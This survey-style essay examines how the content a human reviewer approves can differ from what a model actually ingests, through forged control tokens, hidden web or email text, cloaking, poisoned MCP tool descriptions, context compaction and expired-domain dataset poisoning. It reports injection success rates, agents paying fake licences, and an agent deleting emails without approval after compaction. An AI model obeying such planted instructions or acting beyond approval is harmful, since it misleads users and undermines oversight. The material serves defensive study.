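Each control token has a written form made of ordinary characters, which can also appear in a document. In Qwen3, the marker that opens a turn is 12 characters long. The model may receive it as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, depending on the tokenizer's settings. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the request and the audit log look the same in both cases. A reviewer can see the marker in the supplier's document but can't tell whether the model will treat it as the end of the document and the start of a new instruction.

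Zhan and colleagues measured how much this matters with 400 simulated tasks in which a tool's output contained an instruction to call a harmful tool. The output also contained forged markers, which the model received either as reserved or as ordinary tokens. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens takes more tokens, so the researchers split other words in the reserved version so that both versions had the same number. The table shows how often the model followed the instruction. In the last column, plain words such as "System:" replaced the markers.

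| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Across these tasks and another set involving data theft, reserved tokens raised the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four models. Qwen3-8B was the exception because it usually recognized the forged turn from the text alone. When the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, the gap on the harmful-tool tasks grew from about 8 to 50 points, which suggests that it needed to reason to interpret the ordinary characters but not the reserved token.

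An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect on Qwen3-8B. Splitting the markers lowered the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result and attributed it to a ceiling effect, because the probability in the chosen cases was too close to 100% to reveal a difference. For Llama-3.1, the same probability fell by 40 points.

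*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 tokenizers for popular open chat models. All of them turned the written form of a control token into the reserved token when it appeared in a user's message. A commonly recommended setting prevents this for some control tokens, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still converted others with the setting switched on. The setting most often missed the control tokens for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

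Another result from Yang and colleagues at first seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues. Averaged over five models, a plain injected instruction succeeded 62.5% of the time. Adding a forged user turn raised this to 99.9% with reserved tokens and 92.8% with ordinary ones. Even misspelled markers reached 93.0%, so in this test the appearance of a boundary mattered more than the token number.

The two studies largely agree once their test conditions are taken into account. In the first test, the forged turn already succeeded 92.8% of the time with ordinary tokens, so reserved tokens could add little. The type of token mattered much more when Yang and colleagues told the models to treat the user's message as data. Llama-3.1-8B then followed 4.1% of plain injected instructions, 98.3% of those in a turn forged with reserved tokens, and 50.0% of those in a turn forged with ordinary tokens. Forged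 tool results, which are closer to what Zhan and colleagues tested, succeeded 33.1% of the time with reserved tokens and 7.4% without them. When an operator has told an agent to distrust documents, its resistance to injected instructions may therefore depend heavily on whether the markers are read as reserved or ordinary tokens, which reviewers cannot see.

Preventing documents from producing control tokens does not completely remove the problem. After Zhan and colleagues blocked these tokens, a search for other spellings brought the attack's success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the original. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose internal representations were close to those of the control tokens.

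Harmless documents can have the same problem. For example, a manual for programmers may quote a model's control markers. When Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit such markers in a block of text, the models succeeded only 8.5% of the time with standard tokenization, but 59.9% of the time when the markers were encoded as ordinary tokens. A person checking the manual would see nothing wrong, because the text is correct.

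### Retokenization drift

An agent's messages and tool calls, along with the results it receives, also become part of its later input. If software saves the agent's tokens as text and later encodes that text again, the new tokens may differ from the originals. *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, calls this *retokenization drift*. In its example, a model generates "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer later splits the word into "HAV" and "ING".

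This can happen because several token sequences can decode to the same text, but encoding that text always gives the same sequence. In a made-up vocabulary from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), "Hel" is token 3, "lo" is token 7 and "Hello" is token 4. A model that generates 3 and 7 produces "Hello", but encoding "Hello" gives 4. In the notation of *T1* (2026), enc is the tokenizer and dec converts tokens back into text, and drift occurs whenever enc(dec(*a*)) ≠ *a* for a token sequence *a*.

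Drift matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes the tokens from successful attempts more likely. If the training software works from re-encoded text, it may adjust the probability of tokens the model never generated. It may also calculate a token's probability using different preceding tokens from those the model had.

Dong and Qin measured how often re-encoding the same text changes its tokens. They tested four models on addition and school mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, re-encoding changed tokens in up to 5.2% of the answers to the school problems. In every other setting, it changed tokens in at most 0.39% of the answers. The affected answers differed in only a few places, so no setting had more than 0.08% of its tokens changed.

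They then deliberately changed tokens to test how sensitive training is. Splitting about one token in 25 moved a single training update 0.556 times as far as replacing every example in the batch. The shifts also tended in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over time. But the effect on final accuracy was uncertain when the researchers trained pairs of models with and without a tenth of the tokens split. The models with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Real re-encoding changes far fewer tokens, so there is little evidence that it does much harm when the text stays the same.

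He and Xie report a much larger effect. They trained a Qwen3-8B agent to solve mathematics problems with Python, and training collapsed before step 50 when their system did not preserve the original tokens. This is a single experiment, and different splits of the same text may not have caused the collapse. Agent software often changes the text as well. For example, a model may write a tool call without spaces after the commas, and the software may add them when it rebuilds the conversation. When Dong and Qin rebuilt nine tool calls, the text changed every time.

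According to LMSYS, the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agent software labels the output of a command as a user message, so each new output can cause the template to remove more of the earlier reasoning. A saved transcript of everything the model wrote would still contain that reasoning, so an auditor might wrongly assume that the model had it available when it took its next step.

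### What a text transcript leaves out

A transcript displayed as text does not show how the tokenizer split a word or whether a control marker arrived as a reserved token. It may also contain invisible characters. Searching the stored string for unusual code points would find those characters, but no search can recover the token split, because different splits produce the same string.

Some of this missing information matters more than the rest. LMSYS compares the tokens an agent used with those the template would produce from scratch. Its checker requires the control tokens that separate messages to have matching token IDs, and compares everything between them as text. It therefore accepts "Hello" however the model split it, but rejects a missing turn boundary. This fits the evidence above for most prose, although an auditor investigating an arithmetic error would also want to know how the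 tokenizer grouped the digits.

Auditors cannot always obtain the token numbers. vLLM can return them for both the prompt and the reply on request, but OpenAI's public API does not provide them, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, its software for training agents. *Polar* (2026) describes the same difficulty with other providers, which may return text or structured tool calls instead. Encoding the transcript again is an unreliable substitute. Microsoft warns that even identical requests can produce substantially different tokens in different serving programs. Training systems such as *ProRL Agent* (2026) avoid the problem by recording the token numbers when the model receives or generates them.

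## Web pages, tool descriptions and shortened contexts

In the cases so far, the reviewer and the model start from the same file, but software converts it differently for each. With web pages, software tools and long working sessions, a server or an agent program can also give the reviewer and the model different content to begin with.

### Five forms of a web page

A web page arrives as HTML, along with styling rules and scripts. HTML is text with tags that mark headings, links and images. The browser turns it into an *element tree*, in which every heading, paragraph and link is a separate item. Scripts can change this tree, and the styling rules determine whether and how each item appears. The browser also builds an *accessibility tree*, a shorter outline for screen-reading software that gives the role and label of each item, such as "link, Home".

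A reviewer sees the displayed page, while an agent may receive a screenshot of it, the element tree written out as HTML, the accessibility tree, extracted text, or some combination of these. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the accessibility tree. However, the accessibility tree may not record that one item covers another, so an agent may click on a button behind an open dialog box. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) points out that an agent that relies on the tree alone also lacks any labels developers left out, even where a person could recognize a button from its icon. Some builders therefore combine the tree with screenshots.

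Benchmarks differ in what they show the agent. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers and phones, mainly uses screenshots because many applications do not provide clean structured data. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses only the accessibility tree because full HTML takes far more tokens. In a comparison of the two input types using Gemini 2.5 Flash, injected text redirected the agent in 8.7% of trials with the tree alone and 10.5% with the tree and screenshots. Each condition had only about 105 trials, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

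### Why extraction keeps hidden text

A simple text extractor collects the text between HTML tags without applying the styling rules that can make a paragraph white on a white background, shrink it to one pixel or hide it entirely. The extractor therefore cannot distinguish a hidden paragraph from a visible one. Many pages hide text for ordinary reasons, such as a menu that opens when the visitor clicks on it, so hidden text alone does not indicate an attack.

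*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this on a home system. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, each in a different place. The last column of the table gives Saxton's results, and the accessibility column follows from the usual rules for building the accessibility tree.

| Place of the instruction | Displayed page | Accessibility tree | Extracted text |
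|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the HTML | No | No | No |
| Block that the styling switches off | No | No | Yes |
| White text on white | No | Yes | Yes |
| Description of an image | No | Yes | No |
| One-pixel item marked as hidden from screen readers | No | No | Yes |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six instructions reached the model, but a person could also read one of those, so only three were divergences. One of the six told the assistant to report that the £52 bin subscription was free. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could send email and run commands. Each time, the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. This was one person's test of one page, so it illustrates how extraction works but is little evidence of how often models obey such instructions.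 Saxton uses a separate program to block any session that has read a web page from writing files, sending email or running commands, and does not rely on the model to refuse.

### How common hidden instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Discarding tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Targeted searches of two other databases raised the total to 15,387 instructions. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only known phrases.

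About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and *response headers*, the technical information that a server sends before the page. The researchers tried to load the pages containing the other 4,608 in a browser, but about a third of these instructions had disappeared by then. They classed 2,703 as hidden by styling and only 236 as visible. Their definition of hidden includes any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for body text, so some of that text was probably faint but legible.

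Most of the instructions seemed designed to disrupt or detect automated visitors, for example by telling a model to return random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. When Google scanned public web pages, it also found mostly pranks, search-ranking tricks and attempts to keep AI systems away. It counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but did not publish the underlying numbers, so the increase may be from a small base.

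Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these instructions. They gave each model every page in four forms.

| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

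The HTML and the raw response were too long for some models' context windows, which caused the high failure rates. These failures do not explain why models obeyed less often with HTML, because excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the tags help a model detect that an instruction is hidden, while extraction turns it into ordinary text. The comparison is not exact, because an instruction in a response header could reach the model only in the raw form. Still, it suggests that extracted text, which takes the least compute to process, lacks a useful warning sign.

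### Attacks on agents and inboxes

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two criminal campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first used a fake documentation page for a Python library. Hidden text and metadata told agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Human visitors saw the payment options but not these instructions. Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. Four paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama.

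The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official source. GPT-5.4 accepted the site when given other web pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other source. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site.

Neither campaign is known to have succeeded against a real agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the fake licence, so they may have come from earlier frauds. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement containing 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. None of these is confirmed to have succeeded either. Both companies' reports include a fake blog about running that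 tries to make agents buy shoes, so they partly describe the same activity.

Formatted emails also use HTML and can hide text in the same ways. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers research that the security company Barracuda published in October 2026. One email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open and a hidden instruction that could make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. A reader who would have ignored the email might then open it because of the assistant's summary.

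Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task for changing the supplier's payment details. A clerk working from the assistant's summary would see a task that is not in the displayed email and might assume they had missed it when reading the email. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Other hidden text targets security filters. According to an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with harmless hidden text that makes them look less suspicious to a filter.

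### Pages that only AI visitors receive

A web server can also send an agent a different page from the one it sends a person. Agents usually identify themselves with a name, such as ChatGPT-User, which the server can use to decide how to respond. Serving different content to different visitors at the same address is called *cloaking*.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tested 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 for *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. They requested each page as an ordinary Chrome browser and under 15 other names, all from the same network within a minute or two. They repeated the Chrome visits to measure how much each page changed on its own. The table gives the share of sites that refused a visitor or sent it different text.

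| Visitor's name | Refused | Different text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Refusal was therefore much more common than altered content, and sites often altered content for the unknown bot too. The researchers could only imitate the AI companies' bots, and many sites check whether a bot's network address belongs to the company it names. When the researchers asked Anthropic's real service to fetch 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation, it received 77% of them. The measured rates therefore overstate how often sites refuse requests made for Claude's users, and possibly for users of other large companies' products.

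The researchers found text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers on only four sites. Three served harmless notes or documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI visitors pages containing a bank's sponsored text, which it left out of the pages it sent to browsers and Google's search crawler. A person who asked an assistant about one of these articles and then opened the article to check the answer would not have seen the advertisement.

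Some sites address models openly in a file named llms.txt, which 17% of the web domains in the study publish. On about 70 sites, the file contained instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer or which of its products to recommend. Anyone can open the file, but ordinary visitors have no reason to. When Chen and colleagues gave models the file, its instructions influenced the models' answers, even with a warning that retrieved text was untrusted.

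The study compared only text and sampled at most three pages per site, so it could have missed altered images and changes deeper in a site. But it shows that reviewers cannot reliably check what an agent received by opening the same link, so the agent program has to save its own copy.

### Tools approved by name

The model input also includes descriptions of the agent's tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A program called an MCP server supplies the tools and their descriptions, but the user may see only each tool's name or a short summary.

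Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the problem in Cursor, a programming agent. The security company made a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but its full description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and send their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call without showing these instructions. It displayed only a simplified name, and even the expanded view omitted some of the data that the call would send.

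In a second experiment, the description of the adding tool contained an instruction to redirect any email sent with a different, trusted tool. The agent sent the emails to the attacker without ever using the adding tool. Reviewing an agent's tool calls might therefore not reveal which description influenced it. An MCP server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs recommended that agent programs show users the full description and compare its checksum with the approved version before each use. The experiments date from April 2025, so they do not describe Cursor's current approval screen.

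Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a tool description can influence the model before the model uses any tool. Even if an agent program asks for permission before every call, it has already put the description into the model's input by the time it asks. Suppose the clerk's company connects a currency converter whose description contains an instruction about payments. The clerk could refuse every request to convert currency, and the instruction would still be in the model's input when the agent prepared the next payment.

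HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes MCPTox, a benchmark that measures how often models follow instructions hidden in tool descriptions. Researchers altered 353 real tools from 45 servers and tested them on 20 models. On average, the models followed the hidden instructions in 36.5% of cases, and the worst model did so in 72.8%. More capable models were often more susceptible because they were better at following instructions. The figures cover older models and descriptions that the researchers wrote as attacks, so they do not indicate how many tools in use contain hidden instructions.

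### Comments that disappear on display

Programmers often give agents instructions in Markdown files, which can contain HTML comments. Websites and editors hide these comments when they display the formatted file. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes how this affects skill files, which agents receive as raw text. Someone who reviews the formatted version can approve a skill without seeing an instruction in a comment.

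The opposite happens with CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes as a way to give Claude Code persistent instructions. *Claude internals* quotes the documentation as saying that Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from this file before adding it to the context, so a reviewer who opens the raw file would see comments that the model does not receive. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a comment alone whether it reaches the model, because that depends on the type of file and the agent program.

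The model also may not have loaded the whole file. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), an agent initially loads only a skill's name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. It loads the main instructions when it activates the skill, and any supporting files when it needs them. If the description is misleading or too vague, the agent may never load the instructions that the reviewer checked. For CLAUDE.md files, Anthropic advises users to run the /context command, which lists the files that Claude Code loaded.

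### When the model has only part of the record

A person may have read a whole document or followed a whole session when the model has only part of it. Truncation, described earlier, can cause this, and so can retrieval. Suppose the clerk has read a 60-page supply contract and asks the agent whether a penalty for late delivery applies. The search returns the penalty clause on page 12 but misses an exception on page 47. The text the model receives is accurate but incomplete, so if the agent quotes the clause, the clerk can check the quotation against the contract and still accept a wrong answer.

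Long sessions create a similar problem through *compaction*, which replaces the history with a model-written summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that do this when a session approaches the context limit. The user may remember an instruction, or scroll back to it, when it is no longer in the model's context.

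*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent initially complies. Compaction then drops that condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. The user's message made sense given the conversation on the screen, but the agent was working from the compacted version.

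Such conditions seem especially vulnerable. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between programmers and agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. An agent can often recover lost information about its work by rereading the project's files, but many of the user's rules exist only in the conversation. Standard tests may not reveal the loss, since forcing models with million-token context windows to compact at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens barely changed their scores.

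*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from another reason agents break rules in long sessions, which is that models use information in the middle of a long input poorly. Overlooking a rule that is still in the input is a model error, whereas losing the rule to compaction is a divergence, and a more attentive model would do no better. The paper also describes a deliberate attack in which outside content influences the summary so that it omits a legitimate safety rule. The content need not contain a harmful command, because the rule's absence makes the harmful action possible.

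*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent cannot detect these errors from the shortened context alone, because the summary does not indicate what it omits. Keeping the original history in a file for the agent to consult did not consistently improve results in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. *Lost in Context Compaction* instead proposes a separate program that extracts the user's conditions and preserves them outside the summary.

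Storing rules in files also helps, but the file's location matters. According to Morph's *CLAUDE.md Examples (2026)*, Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder after compaction, but reloads those in subfolders only when it next reads something there. Until then, the user can open a subfolder's rules and find them unchanged while the model is working without them.

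## What a human approval is worth when the versions differ

When the clerk checks an invoice and tells the agent to pay it, the company treats that approval as a reason to trust the payment. The possibility of divergence weakens this reason, and the argument has four steps:

1. An approval is evidence only about what the reviewer inspected.
2. The model acts on its own input.
3. The reviewed version and the model input can differ materially without any sign that the reviewer would notice.
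4. The approval therefore does not by itself support trust in the model's action.

An approval can draw on more than the displayed page. The clerk may know the supplier or compare the total with a purchase order, and either gives some evidence about the payment regardless of what the model received. The approval also counts for more if the company has tested how its ingestion layer handles this type of file. The conclusion includes the words "by itself" because this extra support comes from outside the inspection.

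The second step follows from the definition of the model input, but it matters only if a model affects the outcome. For example, if the clerk enters the payment by hand, hidden text in the invoice has no effect on it.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. In Liu and Ming's tests, the altered claims were invisible in ten PDF programs, but a careful reviewer might still find some other clue.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this step. Let *e* be the share of approved inputs with a problem that the reviewer could have seen but missed, and *d* the share with a material difference. An approved input can be unsafe to act on only if at least one of these applies, so:

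share of approved inputs that are safe to act on ≥ 1 − *e* − *d*

A more careful clerk lowers *e* but doesn't affect *d*. If the company knows *e* is 1% but has no estimate of *d*, it can't use the formula to guarantee anything.

Careful review also raises the share of remaining problems that reviewers can't see. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 invoices show a false total on the page and another 20 have one only in the extracted text. A clerk who catches 18 of the visible ones leaves 22 bad invoices, and 20 of those have the false total only in the extracted text. A fraudster who expects careful review has more reason to hide the false total there.

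### A court filing with a second message

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in Connecticut Superior Court that contained white text in 3-point type. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the text included an instruction for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing, and a request for "remediation" of a clerk's earlier decision against Elliott.

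Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. They describe the resulting August 6 decision as apparently the first in the US to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. After the court ordered Elliott to explain himself, he hid more text, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing. The court withdrew his permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper. This also removes the hidden layer, because a scan of a printed page captures only what is visible.

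The case is mixed evidence for the argument. The hidden text left a visible gap, but only because it took up space on the page. There is no gap when hidden text shares its place with visible words, as happens when a font's character map is wrong. The hidden instruction also had no effect on any ruling, since the court does not use AI to review filings. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge as saying that the attempt itself was wrong. The judge compared it to a private communication with the court, because the opposing side could not see the text or answer it. If the court had used an AI summary, both the judge and the defendant's lawyers could have read the motion carefully without learning what had influenced that summary.

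Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had described this risk about a year earlier in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*. He asked whether "our systems sometimes ingest one document while the judge reads another". His examples were a summary that favours one side, an automated check that passes a defective filing, and a sorting program that moves a case to the front of the queue. He presented this as a thought experiment and accepted that vendors might already remove hidden text. The Connecticut case is not the only real one. Masnick and Moody's *Prompt injection stories* mentions lawyers who were fined for trying the same thing in a Brazilian labour court earlier in 2026.

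### Peer review

A journal or conference treats a referee's report as evidence that a qualified person has judged the paper. If the referee gives the PDF to a model and submits the model's answer, the judgement depends on text that the referee may never have seen.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found hidden instructions such as "give a positive review only" in 17 preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The AI Incident Database's *'Positive review only'* (2025) records that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

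*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions work by having 12 models review 898 papers from two AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without a hidden instruction to give only a positive review. A person saw a harmless line, such as a copyright notice, where text extraction returned the instruction. For each model, the researchers looked at the papers it had originally scored below 8 out of 10. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 73% to 74% of these papers, depending on the conference and year, and gave 63% to 69% of them at least an 8. GPT-5.4 raised its score for only 7% to 13%, and some of those increases may be ordinary variation between runs.

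The choice of model therefore matters a lot, but the conference may not know which model a referee used, or whether the referee used one. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of researchers said they use AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used hidden text to enforce rules on reviewers' use of language models. Some reviewers had agreed not to use the models at all. For each submitted paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added a hidden instruction telling a model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review is very unlikely to contain the right pair by coincidence.

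They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. Someone checked each review by hand in case the reviewer was only mentioning the hidden text. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test would give that reviewers can miss a difference between the two versions. The reviewers were machine learning researchers, and the hidden instruction was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, yet hundreds of them submitted text containing the planted phrases. The organizers expected to catch only the most careless cases, so 795 is a minimum. But these reviewers may have barely looked at the paper or the model's answer, so the result does not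 show how often an attentive reader would miss the difference.

### Datasets that change after curation

A dataset of web images often lists only web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. A model may therefore train on a different version of a picture from the one the curator examined at the same address.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied how someone could exploit this delay. Domain names expire if their owners stop paying, and the next buyer controls what the old addresses return. The researchers calculated how much of each dataset someone could control by buying expired domains.

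| Dataset | Release | Number of images | Images on expired domains | Share controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

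Control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only "not found" messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered.

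Altering a very small share of a dataset's images is enough to affect a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. They left the captions unchanged, because someone who buys a domain cannot edit the dataset's list. In 60% of their tests, the model misclassified a chosen image as they intended. In more than 90% of attempts, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as unsafe. A curator who inspected 10,000 random pictures from that copy would have had about a one in 40 chance of seeing any of the replacements.

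Publishing a digest of each picture lets downloaders discard any file that does not match, but the digest changes even if a website only resizes a picture or saves it in another format. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available pictures, apparently for mostly harmless changes. *Perceptual hashes*, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match one.

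Wikipedia datasets have a related problem, even though they contain the text itself. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained when it was copied. An article may therefore remain vandalized in the training data after an editor has restored it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, ignoring obstacles such as account bans. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would remove most such edits.

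#### Changes since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added digests of their images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the most widely used download program. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no digests.

Some newer collections avoid the problem by storing the pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers can keep their own copies because they understand the images to be in the public domain. Copyright prevents most web collections from doing this. LAION released a cleaned version of its largest collection in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). The pictures at the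 remaining links can still change.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes lists of web addresses as the normal way to release a web image dataset, and notes that an address's owner can replace the picture. *Theia* (2026) reports that some addresses in Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs whose labels refer to web addresses, were dead, and that others returned an error page under an image's file name. The researchers' downloader accepts a file only once it is complete, then replaces failed addresses with others from the list. This removes broken files, but a complete picture of something else could still get through under the old label.

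Many developers now have a model write new captions from the pictures they download. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, did this for about 490 million images from collections that include DataComp, Conceptual 12M and parts of LAION. A new caption describes the downloaded picture, so it repairs a mismatch between image and text. It does not restore the curator's approval, because a picture that had replaced the one the curator approved would also get an accurate caption and stay in the dataset.

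### Labels made from full-size images

A label can be wrong for a model even if nobody changes the file. Suppose an annotator reads the serial number on a crate in a full-size photograph and enters it as the correct answer. If the training software then shrinks the photograph until the number is illegible, the label is true of the original, but the model's input doesn't support it. Training on many such examples rewards a model for stating details that are missing from its input.

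Cakiroglu and colleagues raise this problem for models that check other models' reasoning about images. People decide whether a reasoning step is correct from the full-size image, but the checking model receives a processed version. Error studies have a similar weakness. The researchers cite one in which a judge model attributed 86.9% of a strong model's mistakes in visual mathematics to perception. The judge could not verify what information had reached the model it was judging, so the ingestion layer may have caused some of these mistakes.

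### Logs, investigations and blame

Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount, and the company's log contains the invoice's file name, the clerk's approval and the payment. An investigator opens the invoice in the clerk's viewer, sees the right total and concludes that the model misread it. But if the extracted text had a different total, the extraction software caused the error, and the company might replace a working model and keep the faulty software.

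Keeping the original file lets people investigate better. Koebler's publication, 404 Media, downloaded Elliott's filings from the court's website and found the hidden text independently. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for the 2018 dataset, so they could tell exactly which pictures had changed. For LAION-400M they had only numerical summaries of the images, so they could measure similarity but could not check whether files were identical.

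Rerunning a model with a better copy of an image can fail to reveal that the first copy was inadequate, because the investigator may enlarge the wrong part. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested such reruns on 1,280 reasoning steps from existing benchmarks. Giving the model a higher-resolution crop lowered the average probability it assigned to the correct verdict by 2.1 percentage points. Choosing the best of ten crops with knowledge of the correct verdict raised it by 3.5 points, so some errors were fixable with a better view.

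Hidden text also makes it hard to tell who is to blame. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS used concealed instructions in 2026 to detect AI-written reviews. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, saw some of the text when he converted a PDF to a Word file. He assumed the paper's authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading other researchers' comments online. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the text in the organizers' copy of her own paper. An author can therefore check and approve a manuscript and still be blamed for an instruction that someone else added later.

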